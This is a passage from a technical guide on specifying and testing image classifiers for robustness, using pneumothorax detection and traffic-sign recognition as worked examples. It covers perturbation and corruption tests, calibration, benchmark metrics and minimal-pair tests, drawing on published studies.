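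Relations can be wrong. Wu and colleagues tested five relations on three heart disease models with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, using data from 303 people examined for the disease. One relation required that a larger ST depression, a sign of poor blood supply on a heart trace, should not lower the predicted risk. All three models broke it in 77% to 87% of test cases. When different models all fail this consistently, it makes sense to check the data too, because reversed labels would have the same effect. Another relation required the prediction to stay the same when the patient's recorded sex changed, although the risk of heart disease differs between men and women. Wu and colleagues propose having clinicians review each relation and checking its direction against real patient data, but they had not yet done either for these five.

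### Setting ranges by measurement

A range should come from records of the conditions in which the classifier will operate. Hospital image files, for example, usually include the machine's manufacturer and the tube voltage. If a year of files shows voltages from 80 to 125 kilovolts, that is a sensible starting range, but it also has to cover the new machines if the hospital is about to replace its portable ones.

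A team can use weather records in the same way for driving. Hawkins grades rain and fog as "none", "low", "medium" or "high", which two testers could easily interpret differently. The team could define "high" rain as the hourly rainfall exceeded 1% of the time at the local weather station. It would then photograph signs in rain that heavy and check that its artificial rain hides about as much of the sign.

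These records show which changes will occur, but not whether people can still read the sign afterward. To set a limit on acceptable change, Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 people altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether each one contained a car. They scored each alteration's visual change from 0 (no visible loss of quality) to 1 (all visual information lost). The tolerated range ends where people's accuracy falls significantly below their accuracy on the original photographs. Within that range, a classifier's accuracy should not fall either.

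The limit for artificial frost was 0.84 on ordinary photographs and 0.61 on very small, low-resolution images. The limit for random colour changes on ordinary photographs was 0.48. Hu and colleagues conclude that a limit is valid only for the kind of images used to set it. None of the 13 classifiers they tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but some missed them only slightly, such as ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08% under noise. A project team would have to decide how large a drop it can accept.

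Fixed test levels can miss much of the range of visual change. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, repeated the approach with 7,718 participants and 14 kinds of alteration. Human accuracy fell slowly at first, then quickly after a turning point that differed between alterations. ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark with five preset levels per alteration, covered only 33% to 59% of the range of visual change for the nine alterations compared. For Gaussian noise, it had almost no images in the milder half of the range.

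When the tolerated range is based on human accuracy, a study with few participants will tend to make it too wide, because a statistical test needs plenty of data to detect a small fall in accuracy. Showing each image for only 200 milliseconds makes the range too narrow for road signs, because a driver usually sees a sign for longer. The measure of visual change also doesn't apply to rotations and other geometric changes. For medical images, the participants have to be qualified to read them.

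Human performance is best treated as a minimum. Under heavy Gaussian noise, three of the networks tested by Shen and colleagues were more accurate than people. Hawkins requires the sign detector to be at least as good in fog as a competent driver, and reports that the chosen model met its accuracy target up to a haze setting of 0.5. This setting is a parameter of the image-editing method, so testers still have to work out what visibility in metres it represents.

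### Doubtful cases and hazards

For a doubtful pneumothorax, the oracle could be a panel of radiologists or a CT scan, which shows small amounts of air better than an X-ray. If air shows on the CT but not on the X-ray, a panel that sees only the X-ray will answer "no pneumothorax". The specification therefore has to state whether the label describes the patient or what is visible in the image.

A CT scan also has to be taken close in time to the X-ray. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* used pairs of CT scans and X-rays taken a median of 52 minutes apart for patients with a pneumothorax. The researchers excluded 22 affected sides of the chest because doctors had inserted a drain after the first image and before the second.

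The hazard ranking should reflect how serious a wrong answer would be, how often the change occurs, and whether anyone would notice in time. A missed pneumothorax ranks high because it can be fatal and nothing draws attention to it. For stop signs, Hawkins requires correct detection in 95% of video frames within 80 metres of the sign. False detections matter too, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind.

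The team has to rank image changes because they combine in so many ways. Hawkins lists six features (rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage), each with three or four levels. That gives 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across the 43 classes of sign in the dataset, which has only about 52,000 images. Some combinations can't occur, but the team still can't test all the others equally well.

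### Two example specifications

The ranges in these tables are illustrative, except for the 5 mm in ClearRead's statement and the 80 metres and glare angles in Hawkins's example.

**Pneumothorax classifier for sorting a radiologist's queue**

| Change | Range | Required response | Hazard if violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drain erased, air unchanged | Any drain | Still "pneumothorax" | Untreated patients missed |
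| Air pocket widened | From 5 mm upwards | Score falls by no more than 0.01 | Dangerous cases placed behind mild ones |
| Different scanner or exposure | Machines and settings in the hospital's records | Same answer, score within 0.05 | Cases missed after a scanner is replaced |
| Blur added | Up to the level where radiologists begin to miss cases | Same answer; beyond the range, reject the image | Small pneumothorax missed |
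| Air removed, drain left in place | Lung fully expanded | Changes to "no pneumothorax" | Recovered patients delay urgent ones |
| Skin fold added to a healthy chest | Folds that radiologists recognise as such | Still "no pneumothorax" | False alarms delay urgent cases |

**Traffic-sign classifier**

| Change | Range | Required response | Hazard if violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain or fog added to a stop sign | Up to the level where drivers can still recognise it at 80 m | Still "stop" | Car enters the junction |
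| Speed limit changed from 80 to 30 | Any legible sign | Changes to "30" | Car drives too fast |
| "Turn left" sign mirrored | Exact mirror image | Changes to "turn right" | Car turns the wrong way |
| Sun glare added | Angles of 0 to 60 degrees, sign still legible | Same class | Sign missed |
| Car approaches the sign | From 80 m to 10 m | Score for the correct class falls by no more than 0.01 | Late braking |
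| Stop sign removed | Background unchanged | No longer "stop" | Needless stop, rear-end collision |

### Drawing relations from traffic rules

Traffic rules describe how drivers should respond to many changes on the road. *AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used language models to convert 38 German and 72 Californian rules into metamorphic relations, each with a "given, when, then" form. For example, given a car approaching an intersection, when the program adds a red light at the roadside, then the car should slow down.

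Three language models each turn a rule into a candidate relation, using a fixed vocabulary of road types, changes and driving responses. A language model then answers three yes-or-no questions about each candidate, such as whether the rule supports it, and the program keeps the best candidate. Another model describes a recorded driving scene so that the program can find a relation that fits it. Image generators then make the change in that relation and produce a short video.

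Three experts judged whether the relations matched the rules, and agreed or strongly agreed that they did in 93.3% of cases for Germany and 94.4% for California. Some of the exceptions were relations that hold only under a condition. For example, one relation required a car to slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears, which is wrong if the car is already driving at 40 km/h. The program avoids this by picking only scenes where the car is above the limit.

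Producing usable tests was harder. Only 40.7% of the German tests and 47.9% of the Californian ones passed the automatic validity checks, mostly because the image editor failed to make the requested change. Tests based on nine relations written by experts passed more often in Germany (50.4%) but less often in California (38.8%). The language models' main advantage was variety, since their valid tests covered 46 kinds of change compared with the experts' nine.

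Liang and colleagues also asked 15 licensed drivers to judge how driving models responded in 118 of the tests. The drivers agreed with the relations in 66.2% of cases. This is only modestly better than the roughly 50% expected by chance, given that the relations classed 44% of the responses as violations and the drivers 48%. In one disputed test, a car slowed for a red light, which satisfied the relation, but drivers expected it to stop. In another, a car kept its speed in snow, which broke the relation, but drivers thought the speed was safe. Language models can produce a useful first draft of these relations, but people still need to check each relation's conditions and required response.

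### How the specification goes wrong

A factor missing from the specification is the hardest error to spot, because no test will reveal it. Chest drains, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues noticed, are an example. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports that CheXNet, a chest X-ray classifier, did poorly on pneumothoraces of every size when no drain was present. A specification that listed size but not drains would have missed the problem. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* notes that public datasets often lack the labels needed to look for such factors. That study used 6,434 X-rays that radiologists had annotated for pneumothorax size and location and for inserted tubes.

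A range can also be so wide that the correct label changes or disappears. Hawkins's list includes obscuration of up to 50%. A half-covered stop sign is usually recognisable from its shape, but if snow covers the left half of a speed-limit sign, only the 0 of a 30 or an 80 is visible. A classifier that still answers "30" is guessing, and a test that marks the guess correct encourages over-invariance, so each class of sign may need its own limit on obscuration.

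Experts may disagree about whether a change should alter the answer. *Beyond Algorithms* (2026) notes that labels in medical imaging are often noisy or indirect, and that the task depends on the clinical context. Wu and colleagues plan to have two or three physicians review each relation, and to revise or remove any on which fewer than 80% agree. With so few reviewers, that means they must be unanimous. Removing a disputed relation also removes its test, even if the hazard is serious. It is often better to narrow the relation to the range of changes the experts agree on, and to look for evidence on the rest. A CT scan can settle whether air is present, but the hospital has to decide whether a 3 mm pneumothorax should raise an alarm.

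If a test reuses the list of alterations from training, a classifier that learned a harmful invariance from those alterations will probably pass. For example, if the developers mirrored road signs without changing the labels, the test would fail a classifier that correctly answered "turn right" to a mirrored "turn left" sign. Hawkins has people outside the development team create the final test images. It makes sense to have them write the list of changes too, starting from the classifier's intended use.

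## Testing with changes that should leave the answer alone

Once a specification lists a darker exposure or light rain as a nuisance change, testers can make that change to held-out images and compare the classifier's answers before and after. Researchers call these changes perturbations, or corruptions if they degrade the image. The tests don't require collecting images from new patients or more driving, so a team can repeat them every time it retrains the classifier.

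### Running a perturbation test

1. Choose transformations from the specification, with several severities for each, from barely visible to the edge of the tolerated range.
2. Apply them to held-out images, and save the settings and random seeds so that another team can recreate the same images.
3. Show the oracle a sample of the altered images, mostly from the highest severities, and drop any setting at which the correct label no longer holds.
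4. Run the classifier on both versions of each image at the operating threshold, the score above which the system will report a disease in use.
5. For every transformation and severity, record the flip rate, the sensitivity (the share of diseased images the classifier flags), the specificity (the share of healthy images it clears) and the calibration.

The right transformations depend on the task. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a tool, DeepBench, that uses a different set of corruptions for each field and reports how often the predicted label changes. Many transformations can also go in either direction. For example, an X-ray can be too dark or too bright, and a classifier may classify correctly under only one of these conditions.

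Testers often skip the third step when they use a ready-made benchmark. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity of the ImageNet-C benchmark because the damage often hides the object. Testers who kept such images would count a classifier as over-sensitive when it stopped naming an object that nobody can see.

Calibration is the match between a classifier's scores and how often it is right. If it gives 100 answers with a score of 90%, about 90 of them should be correct. A common summary, the expected calibration error, sorts the answers into groups by score and averages the gaps:

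$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{average score}_m\bigr|,$$

where group $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $N$ answers. Suppose 200 answers have an average score of 95% but only 85% are right, while 300 have an average score of 70% and 70% are right. The error is $0.4 \times 0.10 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.04$. Testers should compute it separately for each severity. A system that refers uncertain cases to a doctor relies on the scores dropping as the images get worse. If they stay high, it will keep answering when it should refer.

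### Why AUC can stay level while answers change

Developers often report only the AUC before and after a perturbation. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if the perturbation raises or lowers every score by the same amount.

Suppose a classifier gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 to three patients with a disease, and 0.45, 0.3 and 0.1 to three healthy patients. A threshold of 0.5 classifies all six correctly. A new exposure setting then multiplies every score by 0.7, so the diseased patients score 0.63, 0.49 and 0.42, and the healthy ones 0.32, 0.21 and 0.07. Every diseased patient still ranks above every healthy one, so the AUC is still 1, but sensitivity has fallen from 100% to 33%. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would correct the errors under the new setting but cause a false alarm under the old one, for the healthy patient who scored 0.45. A hospital that uses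 both settings therefore can't classify every patient correctly with a single threshold.

*Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification* (Islam, Li and Glocker, 2023) tested two convolutional networks and two transformers on altered medical images. The researchers blurred each image and both raised and lowered its contrast, brightness, sharpness and gamma (a correction that mainly affects mid-greys), with six severities for each type of change. The test images included 38,240 chest X-rays from CheXpert, the dataset they had trained on, roughly 55,000 from MIMIC-CXR, another collection, and about 21,000 pictures of skin lesions. In most cases the AUC hardly moved, but the true and false positive rates at a fixed threshold shifted. The size of the shift also differed between diagnoses, so an average over all of them would hide the largest shifts.

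The transformers' rates were much more stable than those of the convolutional networks, although tests on unaltered images showed little difference between them. For detecting fluid around the lungs, DenseNet-121 had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88 on unaltered CheXpert images, depending on the patient group, and the vision transformer had 0.87 to 0.88. When Islam and colleagues trained the same transformer without pretraining it on ImageNet, it became much less stable under perturbation, but its AUC on the unaltered images fell by no more than 0.01 in any group. They conclude that pretraining may matter more for robustness than architecture does.

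### Skin lesions photographed twice

The most informative medical study of this kind, *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, also tested real repeat photographs. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell melanomas from benign moles and confirmed that the networks did at least as well as dermatologists on standard measures. For each test set, they then chose a threshold at which their main model was as sensitive as the dermatologists. The threshold for 101 lesions from a remote dermatology service was a melanoma score of 20.9%.

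Rotating or mirroring the pictures, or changing their brightness or contrast, changed the answer for 16 of the 101 lesions. Across the test sets, this share ranged from 6.5% to 22%. The median change in score was only 0.014. That shift would move a score of 0.205 across the threshold to 0.219, but would not change the answer for a score of 0.600. A model with many scores near its threshold will therefore have a high flip rate even if each score is fairly stable.

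Young and colleagues counted a lesion if any of the transformations pushed its score across the threshold. These percentages are therefore not flip rates for a single change, and adding more transformations could have raised them but not lowered them.

For 79 lesions, the remote service had several photographs from the same visit. The model gave inconsistent answers for 24 of them, or 30%, nearly twice the rate for the artificial changes. Part of the difference may arise because clinics usually take several views at different angles and magnifications, but photographs would vary in the same way in use. Rotating a finished picture doesn't change the perspective, focus or lighting, all of which change together when a camera moves.

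The model's scores were also overconfident on unaltered images. Results on the validation images implied an accuracy of 90.7%, but the model got 77.2% right on the remote service's images. Averaging the model's scores over several altered copies of each image did not improve the AUC. It may still have made the answers more consistent, since the AUC can stay the same while answers at the threshold change.

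### Corruption benchmarks

A project's own tests show whether its classifier meets its specification. To compare the classifier with other people's models, a team can use a public benchmark, which applies the same corruptions to the same images for every model. The best-known benchmark, Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities.

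Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each model's errors with those of a reference model. If $E_{s,c}$ is the model's error rate for corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}}.$$

The original benchmark uses AlexNet as the reference model. If a model's error rates in fog are 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 45%, and AlexNet's are 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, the model's corruption error for fog is 120/300, or 40%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 corruption types.

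A model can have a low mCE just because it is more accurate on all images. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, so it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images. On clean images it made 55% as many (error rates of 23.9% and 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also computed a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error rate from its corrupted error rate before dividing. ResNet-50 scored 105%, so corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than it reduced AlexNet's.

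The best models have improved a lot since then. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an ImageNet-C error score of 19.6 for a network with seven billion parameters, against 24.1 for DINOv2 and 30.0 for SigLIP 2. The score divides a model's error rate by AlexNet's, which is never above 100%, so the model's actual error rate can't be higher than its score. DINOv3 therefore got at most about 20% of the corrupted images wrong, which is lower than ResNet-50's error rate on clean images.

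Smaller models are still inaccurate at the highest severity. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports 53.0% accuracy at that level with a method that adapts the network to the test images. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested two small vision transformers, slimmed down to save computation, on two newer and harder sets of corruptions. At the highest severity, they averaged about 50% on ImageNet-C̄ and 42% on ImageNet-3DCC, and about 16% on images with bit errors, which damage the stored data. A car's computer may have room only for a network of this size, so the largest models' scores are a poor guide to how accurate that network will be in bad weather.

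Models with similar clean accuracy can also differ widely in their accuracy on corrupted images. *uTHCD-C* (2026) tested nine networks on corrupted images of handwritten Tamil characters, with VGG16-BN as the reference network. ShuffleNet and MnasNet were both more than 97% accurate on clean images, but had mCEs of 1.55 and 1.85. ConvNeXt's mCE was 0.75, so MnasNet made roughly two and a half times as many errors on the corrupted images.

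mCE is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a system. In the fog example, a model with an error rate of 24% at every severity would also score 40%, despite doing far worse than the first model in light fog and far better in thick fog. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which covers 49 types of corruption, uses mCE to rank models but judges the risk of deploying them by the largest drop in performance and the rate of severe failures. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recommends publishing a curve of performance against severity for each kind of weather and lighting.

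### Fog, rain and faulty cameras

Much of this kind of testing for driving goes back to Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*. They altered road images in nine ways, including rotation, blur, fog and rain, and ran them through three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a public self-driving competition. These networks output a steering angle rather than a class, so a flip rate would not work. No single angle is exactly right either. The researchers therefore allowed some error, in proportion to the network's usual error:

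$$(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_{t,i})^2 \leq \lambda \cdot \text{MSE}.$$

Here $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the human driver's angle for image $i$, $\theta_{t,i}$ is the network's angle for the altered image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. If the MSE is 0.06 and the tester sets $\lambda$ to 5, the network passes if its squared error on the altered image is at most 0.30. A small $\lambda$ produces false alarms, and a large one misses real faults.

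DeepTest found thousands of violations. The mean squared error was 0.41 on images that violated the rule and 0.035 on their originals. This difference is partly circular as evidence that the violations were real faults, because the rule selects images with large errors. Some violations were not faults, because a transformation such as rotating the image by 30 degrees may change the correct steering angle. Tian and colleagues therefore reported faults only for transformations that should leave the angle nearly the same.

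Their rain and fog came from Photoshop filters. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), a review, reports the objection that such filters cannot simulate complex weather. A filter can draw streaks across a picture, but it does not make the road shine or the car ahead throw up spray. *DeepRoad* (2018) used the same kind of rule, that steering should be about the same in fine and rainy weather, but produced the weather with a generative network.

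A simulator can change the weather in the scene itself. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. They combined three settings each for cloud, rain, fog, and the sun's height and direction with four levels of obstruction, from none to high, which gave $3^5 \times 4 = 972$ scenarios. They ran another 1,056 with more extreme weather and more kinds of obstruction, including graffiti on the sign. A scenario passed if five object detectors reached an average score of at least 0.75 for the stop sign before the car was 25.55 metres away, its stopping distance, and stayed above that score. Many scenarios passed. Fog and low sun did the most harm, and obstruction worsened the effects of bad weather.

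The pass mark is too lenient for rain. Vassilev and colleagues used 25.55 metres in every scenario, although that distance assumes a dry road. By their formula, a car with a one-second reaction time needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet. A detector that first recognises the sign at 35 metres in heavy rain would therefore pass, even though the car would run past the sign. The detectors were also general-purpose models rather than the software of any car on sale, although a few trials with a real vehicle showed similar deterioration.

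Other recent work provides ready-made test material. *DRIVE-C* (2026) applies 12 corruptions at five severities to real driving footage from 10 kinds of scene. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) simulates dirty and broken cameras by adding four types of camera obstruction to a standard driving dataset, and it also adds radar and lidar faults. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies faults across different kinds of sensor and supplies a toolkit for injecting them. Testing several sensors together matters because a system that combines them may still work with a dirty camera but fail if the radar also stops working.

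### Searching for the worst case

Suppose a classifier should tolerate rotations of up to 10 degrees either way, but it gets a particular X-ray wrong only between 7 and 8 degrees. One random rotation within the tolerated range has a 5% chance of exposing the failure, and 20 random rotations have a 64% chance ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). A grid with steps of 5 degrees would miss it.

If testers sample severities at random, in proportion to how often they occur in use, the flip rate estimates how often answers will change in practice. A worst-case search measures the share of images for which at least one setting in the range changes the answer. In Shifman and Weiss's tests of DINOv2, the worst one-pixel shift changed nearly three times as many answers as a random one. The worst-case figure matters more when the specification requires the answer to hold throughout the range, or when the same bad setting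 will recur, as with a camera mounted at a slight angle.

The simplest search tries every point on a fine grid. This takes too long with more than two or three parameters. A faster method is to start from several random settings, make small adjustments, and keep those that lower the score of the correct class. A longer search finds more failures, so two models are comparable only if both had the same number of tries. Searches also move towards the edge of the range, where the original label is least certain to still apply, so the oracle should check the failures they find.

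DeepTest applied random pairs of transformations and kept those that activated neurons no earlier image had activated, on the theory that this would exercise more of the network's behaviour. Starting from 100 images, it activated 88% of the neurons in one network with 254 new images, while 7,000 images with single changes had activated 75%. But activating a new neuron is not a failure, and neuron coverage was only weakly related to the steering angle in two of the three networks (correlations of about −0.1), so coverage is a doubtful guide to where the errors are.

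Combining changes can expose failures that single changes miss. For example, a traffic-sign classifier with a threshold of 0.5 might give a stop sign a score of 0.9, which drops to 0.7 at dusk or 0.65 with a slightly dirty lens. Both scores pass, but at dusk with a dirty lens the score could fall to 0.45, and the classifier would miss the sign. Only 13 of the 972 scenarios in the first set run by Vassilev and colleagues differ from clear weather and an unobstructed sign in a single respect, so a team that tested one change at a time would have run only those 13.

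Covering every pair of settings takes far fewer runs than covering every combination. For the five weather factors and four levels of obstruction, 18 well-chosen scenarios cover every pair. They could still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as fog, low sun and a branch across the sign, so testers should add high-hazard combinations by hand.

### Choosing between two models with the same accuracy

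Here is an invented example. A hospital is choosing between two pneumothorax classifiers, A and B. It has 2,000 held-out X-rays, of which 200 show a pneumothorax. Each classifier finds 180 of the 200 and raises 100 false alarms, so both have an accuracy of 94%. The testers then reduce the exposure in five steps, and radiologists confirm that they can still read the images at every step. The flip rates are:

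| Severity | Share of the hospital's images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1% | 4% |
| 2 | 20% | 2% | 5% |
| 3 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| 4 | 2% | 11% | 7% |
| 5 | 0% | 30% | 9% |

The simple average of the flip rates is 9.6% for A and 6.2% for B, which favours B. But the hospital's records show that severity 5 never occurs there and severity 4 is rare. A's flip rate is 1.6% and B's is 4.4% when each severity is weighted by how often it occurs. A therefore looks like the better choice, unless the hospital is about to buy portable machines that produce darker images.

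The testers then look at which answers changed. At severity 2, A changes 40 answers, and in 30 of them it misses a pneumothorax it had found in the original image. B changes 100 answers but misses only 6 pneumothoraces it had found before.

| At severity 2 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 2% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 92% | 89% |
| Sensitivity (90% on the originals) | 75% | 87% |
| Specificity (94% on the originals) | 94% | 89% |

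A is better on flip rate and accuracy, but it misses 24 more patients with a collapsed lung. If the classifier is used to move urgent cases up a radiologist's queue, the hospital should prefer B and accept the extra false alarms. It could also ask A's developer to lower the threshold. This would recover most of the lost cases if they now score just below the threshold, but it would also cause more false alarms on normally exposed images. The team would then have to repeat the whole test at the new threshold.

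### When the test resembles the training

The main objection to perturbation tests is that they overstate how robust a classifier is. Data augmentation often includes the same rotations, blurs and brightness changes, so a pass may show only that the classifier handles changes it was trained on. When Islam and colleagues added gamma, contrast and brightness changes to the training, the networks became more stable under those changes, and DenseNet improved the most. Earlier studies that Hendrycks and Dietterich cite found that training on one type of blur does not make a network robust to others.

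In *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images*, Khan and Ahmad (2026) added artificial hairs, ruler marks or light reflections to 500 test images. Their system's accuracy, averaged over the classes, fell by 5.0% of its original value, compared with 9.6% for a standard group of networks. But the test favours their system, because they had trained part of it to ignore variation drawn from images with hairs, rulers and reflections, and designed the artificial versions to imitate some of the same patterns. They warn against reading the result as evidence of broad robustness in real use.

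These tests are useful even though passing them doesn't show that a classifier will work with a new camera. Young and colleagues trained their model on images with changed rotation, brightness and contrast, but it still gave inconsistent answers when they made those changes to new images. A classifier that fails on alterations it has trained on is unlikely to do better with a new camera. The tests also take little enough computing time to run after every update, and because the images stay the same, any difference in the results comes from the model. They help with diagnosis because if an answer changes when someone darkens an image, the darkening caused it, whereas a drop in accuracy at a new hospital could come from the scanner, the patients or the labels.

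Keeping some transformations out of training makes test results less likely to overstate a model's robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on their benchmark's corruptions and ask researchers who do so to state it clearly. They also supply four extra corruptions, including speckle noise and spatter on the lens, for use during development, so that the main 15 stay unseen. A buyer can ask for the developer's list of augmentations and report results separately for transformations on the list and those not on it. If the flip rate is 2% for changes on the list and 15% for comparable changes that aren't, the 15% is the better guide to performance on an unfamiliar scanner. Even unseen filters may imitate such a scanner poorly, which is a reason to test with generated scanner changes as well.

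## Testing with changes that should alter the answer

A classifier that gives every image the same answer passes all the tests in the previous section. To expose over-invariance, testers need images whose correct label has changed, and few projects make them, mainly because checking them takes so much expert time. A computer can darken 1,000 X-rays in seconds, and because the old labels still apply, radiologists only have to check a sample. But if testers erase the nodule from 100 X-rays, radiologists have to confirm every erasure. With three radiologists reading each image, and with 100 originals and 100 control images mixed in, that takes 900 readings.

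A high score on an ordinary test set does not prove that a system uses the image, so these tests are still needed. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, but gave two of them only the question. In one block of 452 questions, the finding was always present, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. One of the text-only systems answered 91.8% of these correctly, 4.5 percentage points more than Gemma-4-26B, a general-purpose model that received the X-rays.

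### Building and scoring minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two images that differ only in the evidence that decides the label. The digits that Tramèr and colleagues redrew by hand come close to this. For a working classifier, the procedure is:

1. Take a relevant change from the specification, and choose originals that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Change only the decisive evidence, such as the nodule, and leave the lead letters, tubes and exposure as they are.
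3. Make a control copy of each original by editing a patch of the same size that has no bearing on the label.
4. Shuffle the originals, edited images and controls, and have experts label them without knowing which is which. Keep a pair only if they agree that the label has changed.
5. Run the classifier at its operating threshold. Record the missed-change rate, the flip rate on the controls, and how far each score moved.

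In the hospital's test, erasing 100 nodules changed 70 answers. Suppose the testers also edit control images without removing the nodule, and 4 answers change. The editing itself then probably explains few of the 70 changes. If 50 control answers had changed instead, the editing could have caused most of the 70.

How far the score moved helps explain the 30 missed changes. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and in 20 of these pairs the score fell from about 0.9 to 0.55. The classifier responded to the loss of the nodule, but not enough to cross the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would correct these answers, though the classifier would then also miss some faint nodules. In the other 10 pairs the score stayed at 0.9, so something else in the image must be producing it. The testers should look for what those 10 X-rays have in common.

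The missed-change rate can understate errors when there are more than two classes, because any new answer counts as a success. If an editor turns an 80 km/h sign into a 30 and the classifier's answer changes from "80" to "50", this doesn't count as a miss, even though a car following the classifier would still drive too fast. Testers should therefore also report the share of changed images that the classifier labels correctly.

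### Lesions, traffic lights and school buses

Testers can erase a lesion from an X-ray or insert one, then check whether the classifier's diagnosis changes accordingly. A classifier that relies on a hospital's corner marker can fail both tests because neither edit changes the marker. Insertion also lets testers choose the lesion's size and position, so they can test cases that may be rare in the held-out images, such as a small nodule behind the heart. As a control, testers can use the same software to paste in a patch of healthy tissue from another X-ray.

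Testers can capture many changes in traffic scenes without editing images. A camera on a tripod can photograph a traffic light just before and just after it changes, or a parked school bus with its stop arm folded and then extended. The background, weather and lens stay almost the same, and the images contain no editing traces. For speed limits, testers can mount two signs in turn on the same post, or edit one digit in a photograph.

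These scenes usually contain more than one cue. Red and green lights differ in both colour and position, and a loading school bus has flashing lights and an extended arm. Testers should start with the complete change as it happens on the road, then change one cue at a time. If the classifier reacts only to the flashing lights, it may miss a loading bus when low sun makes the lights hard to see. Partial changes need their own labels. An extended arm with the lights off could be a fault in the bus, and the specification has to state whether the car should stop. The car may still behave wrongly even if the classifier passes these tests. According to Waymo, its school-bus recall involved an error in a later stage.

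### Support devices that had been edited out

In *PRISM* (2025), Kumar, Kriz and colleagues removed objects from chest X-rays using Stable Diffusion, a program that produces images from text, which they had adapted to X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. A user describes the original X-ray and the wanted version, such as the same chest without medical devices, and the program redraws the image to match. The researchers then ran a classifier that reports fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart, no finding, and support devices such as pacemakers, wires and tubes.

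The classifier still reported support devices after PRISM removed them. Kumar and colleagues think this probably happened because fluid and devices often occur together in the dataset, so the classifier may have treated fluid as a sign of a device. They added edited X-rays to the training data and retrained the classifier. In the example they show, the retrained classifier correctly reports no devices. Its accuracy on the held-out test set also rose, from 86% to 88% for devices and from 80% to 88% for fluid.

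They show the fault through examples and don't give a missed-change rate, but another of their results puts an upper limit on it. When PRISM removed devices, the classifier's prediction moved by 0.845 on average. Suppose this is the device score, on a scale from 0 to 1 with a threshold of 0.5. A removal that leaves the answer unchanged can then move the score by at most 0.5, and any other removal can move it by at most 1, so the classifier missed at most 31% of the removals. That rate would still be far too high for a hospital that relied on the answers, but it would mean that most removals did change the answer.

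The retrained classifier saw PRISM's output during training, so it may have learned to associate the generator's traces with "no devices". Testers can check for this by passing an X-ray through the generator without requesting any change and seeing whether the classifier's answer stays the same. Kumar and colleagues made such copies and found that a classifier's scores hardly changed, but they don't specify whether they tested the original classifier or the retrained one. The retrained classifier's higher accuracy on the held-out test set is better evidence of a real improvement.

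### Swapping in another patient's X-ray

Lotfinia and colleagues avoided leaving traces of editing by replacing the whole image. They kept the question the same and swapped the X-ray for one from another patient, once with the same label for the finding and once with the opposite label. The table covers only answers that were correct on the original X-ray.

| System | Answers changed, opposite label | Answers changed, same label |
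|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO with a simple classifier (image only) | 59.5% | 17.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

Every answer in the first column should have changed, so even the best four systems missed 40% to 52% of the changes. Mistral's answers changed almost as often when the label stayed the same, so its changes had little to do with the finding. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question. It kept all its correct answers even when the researchers replaced every X-ray with a photograph of a cat.

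This test is good at detecting a system that ignores the image, but X-rays from two patients are far from a minimal pair. Lotfinia and colleagues summarise each system by the difference between the two columns, and they point out that this equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one on the replacement X-rays. It therefore measures how accurately the system reads new images. A system that relies on a shortcut and one that can't detect faint findings could get the same result.

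The swapped X-rays also differed in nuisance features, such as the direction in which the beam passed through the chest, which the researchers had not matched. For the four systems that used the image, the difference between the columns was 23 to 42 points overall, but 16 to 34 points on the 680 questions where the directions matched. Some of the apparent response to the disease may therefore have been due to beam direction.

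Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region a radiologist had marked as showing the finding and, as a control, an equal area elsewhere. This is much closer to a minimal pair. The systems were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the marked region than when it did not, so a hospital cannot assume from high confidence that the system used the right evidence.

### Taking the evidence away

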